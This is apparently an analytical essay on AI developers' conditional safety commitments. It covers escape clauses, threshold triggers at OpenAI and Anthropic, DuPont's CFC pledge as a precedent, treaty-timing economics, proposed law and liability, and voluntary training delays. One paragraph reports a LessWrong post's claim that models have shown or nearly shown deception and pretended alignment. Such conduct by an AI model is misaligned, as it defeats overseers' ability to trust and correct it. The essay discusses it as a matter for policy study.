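Clauses that let a developer relax a commitment when a rival breaks it suit a developer in an assurance game, but when several companies adopt them, one failure can spread to the rest. If each of five companies has an independent 90% chance of keeping an expensive promise, and one company's failure releases the others, there is only a 59% chance that all five keep it. Each company also judges for itself whether its rivals are complying, and one that wants to be released has a reason to conclude that they aren't. OpenAI's version limits the damage better than a full exit would, because the company must stay stricter than the worst offender, which limits how far it can loosen its safeguards.

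### What has happened when a trigger was met?

In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. OpenAI announced stronger monitoring, alignment work and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards.

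This conditional commitment did some of what Karnofsky intended. OpenAI named the danger in advance, tested for it, reported the result and used a good deal of computing power in response. But it was also rewriting the framework while the model approached the limit. Although experience with a real case may well produce better rules, a rival relying on the promise would have to accept that OpenAI could revise the terms just as they began to constrain it.

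Anthropic's case is less encouraging, because meeting a threshold had only modest consequences. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company, once it reaches that threshold, to pursue the relevant goals on its own published safety roadmap. A developer sceptical of the risk could agree to that without thinking much about how likely it was to reach the threshold.

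*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that if-then commitments written in 2020 would have called for a pause once AI showed what looked like deception or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things or come close, and nobody paused, so the post argues that companies should now behave as if they had made such commitments. A sceptic could reply that people in 2020 understood these behaviours poorly, and Karnofsky himself warned that commitments might look ill-conceived within a year or two. Both points are fair, but rivals can't put much trust in a company's promise if later knowledge can always excuse the company from keeping it.

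Shared triggers for safety checks would help with the escape clauses. OpenAI has proposed that all developers accept limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show at each successive threshold that their safeguards are adequate before continuing. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal doesn't specify where the threshold lies or how a company would pass, and a developer sceptical of the risk would need both details to judge how burdensome the checks would be.

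### DuPont's promise

A sceptical company has kept a promise of this kind before. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, doubted this claim, but it told Congress, and then the public in 1975 newspaper advertisements, that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer.

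For thirteen years DuPont judged the evidence against CFCs too weak to trigger its promise to stop making them. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Early in 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to keep its promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, writing that the science did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone had already fallen by a few per cent over the populated northern latitudes. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

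The sequence is good evidence that the panel's findings mattered, because little else changed in those twenty days except that the Senate voted, as expected, to ratify the protocol. DuPont also employed atmospheric scientists who could judge the report for its executives, so management didn't have to take the word of the company's critics.

But evidence alone would probably not have been enough. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The company cut back its research on substitutes around 1981, when new regulation looked unlikely. By 1986 it was saying it could have them ready in about five years if customers had a reason to pay for them, and the protocol gave customers that reason. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont supported international limits because it expected to do better than its competitors in the market for replacements. And since the protocol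 was going to halve its CFC business anyway, keeping the promise in 1988 cost DuPont much less than it would have in 1975.

DuPont acted when it did because of the panel's report, and the report could have that effect because of substitutes and regulation. An AI developer would find the same promise harder to keep. Advanced AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody sells a safe replacement for it. The closest thing to a substitute is the unused value in existing models, which Amodei has cited as a reason companies could afford to slow down. DuPont's wording is also a warning, because "reputable evidence" let the company decide for itself whether the condition had been met.

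### Sign before or after the evidence arrives?

Economists who study environmental treaties have found that waiting for better evidence before negotiating can backfire. Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin (1998) modelled three countries that share the benefits of cutting pollution but don't yet know which of them will benefit most. If they negotiate before they know, their prospects look the same and all three can sign. If they wait until they know, the countries with less to gain may drop out, and the three do worse on average.

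Suppose a joint safety rule would be worth 3 to each of two developers, but a coming test will show that one of them has built its models on an unsafe design and must spend 5 to change it. Before the test, each sees an even chance of being that developer and expects to gain 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 from the rule, so both sign. After the test, the developer with the unsafe design would get 3 − 5 = −2 and refuses, even though the total gain is still 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. A side payment could still save the deal, but such payments bring their own difficulties.

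Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph (2011) extended this work to more countries, each of which might discover that its own damage from pollution was high or low. They too found that learning generally reduces what countries gain from a treaty. But Michael Finus and Pedro Pintassilgo (2013) later attributed this harm mainly to uncertainty about who benefits, rather than about how large the benefits are, and found that suitable transfers can offset it.

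All of these models start with countries that look identical and share the same beliefs. AI developers, however, already know roughly who is ahead, and each knows things about its own models that the others don't. A company that has secretly run the test and puts its chance of failure at 90% expects −1.5 from the rule, so it will refuse before any public result. The argument for signing early is therefore weaker for AI developers than for the countries in the models, and it gets weaker as private testing improves.

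Evidence about the size of the danger is different, because a sceptic may sign only if it expects to be shown that the danger is real. A conditional treaty lets it sign before it has to give anything up. The example here uses the simple model's payoffs and the test described earlier, which raises an alarm 60% of the time if the danger is real and 12% of the time if it isn't. Under an enforced conditional treaty, both developers stop if the alarm sounds and otherwise race as before. The table compares the gains from this treaty, relative to a joint race, with those from a treaty that stops both developers whatever the test shows.

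| Developer | Chance it gives the alarm | Its p after an alarm | Gain from stopping regardless | Gain from stopping only after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried (20%) | 22% | 56% | +1.60 | +1.06 |
| Sceptical (1%), trusts the test | 12% | 4.8% | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Sceptical (1%), expects false alarms half the time | 50% | 1.2% | −0.16 | −0.07 |

In this case, agreeing on the test matters more than agreeing on the danger. The sceptic who trusts the test is in deadlock and would reject an unconditional treaty, but gains slightly from the conditional one. Under the conditional treaty, the worried developer keeps about two-thirds of the benefit it would get from stopping unconditionally. The second sceptic has the same p but refuses both treaties, because it expects to have to stop for an alarm it considers uninformative.

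The first sceptic would also accept an enforced treaty after the alarm, but it has reason to sign earlier. By the time of the alarm, one company may have a lead to protect, and everyone will know which reading of the test suits them. The Montreal Protocol is a hopeful precedent. Its negotiators set the Antarctic ozone hole aside because nobody had yet proved its cause, and they signed an agreement to make limited cuts six months before the panel reported. They included a procedure for tightening the limits, which governments used in 1990 to agree on a complete phase-out.

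### Law and liability

A law doesn't need the sceptic's consent, only that of enough legislators. In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of employees.
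- Companies would wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones.
- The government would pace the frontier, in part by blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last principle would turn if-then commitments into law and let the state decide whether their conditions had been met. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputes over judgment calls because risk assessment is still immature. His group would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap avoids arguments about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it restricts companies whether or not the danger appears. That makes it harder for sceptics to accept than a conditional rule, which they can expect never to take effect.

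According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ computing operations was about a hundred times below the level of the leading models and could burden smaller developers. Legislators could address this version of the regulatory capture charge by raising the cutoff. But a higher cutoff would miss dangerous models that need less computing power, and training tends to become more efficient.

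*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the politics may shift in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

The two sides are closer on liability. Sacks prefers it to an approval system. Amodei wants both, and would not let a company escape liability by complying with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability is vital but not enough on its own. Liability resembles a contingent contract, because a company pays only if harm occurs. A developer that sees a 1% chance of a $10 billion claim expects to pay $100 million, and one that sees a 20% chance expects to pay $2 billion. A licence costs both the same from the first day, so a developer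 that sincerely doubts the risk should prefer liability.

The form of liability also matters. Amodei would hold a company responsible when it fails to take reasonable care. The disagreement would then be about what a careful developer would have done about the risk, rather than how large the risk was, and a court may find that easier to judge. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages even if it was careful. Constantin reports that the European Union's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026.

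### Acting alone

A company can also restrain itself without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve its safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). As an experiment, it also promised that after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for capabilities research.

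The delay probably slows progress less than the waiting period does, though it sounds like the larger sacrifice. Lifland's group has a median estimate of two to three days for the delay's slowdown, and thinks this is only slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start in January with better methods than it had in November. The waiting period slows the research itself and applies again with every new frontier model.

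| Measure | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
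| 60-day wait for every model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

The estimates for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses a model built by Lifland's group, so the two sets of figures don't independently confirm each other. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the last approved model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

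Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. If the danger is as close as Häggström thinks, a delay of a few weeks is of almost no use. Lifland views the 14-day wait more favourably, calling it "non-negligible" and seeing value in practising a technique that a law might later require for longer.

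Anthropic also seems to have lost little by the delay. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters figures cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have been reacting to something else in the essay, but they evidently didn't expect the delay to weaken the company's position. A sceptical rival could therefore copy these measures with little to lose, and Anthropic would learn very little about whether that rival would accept a longer wait.
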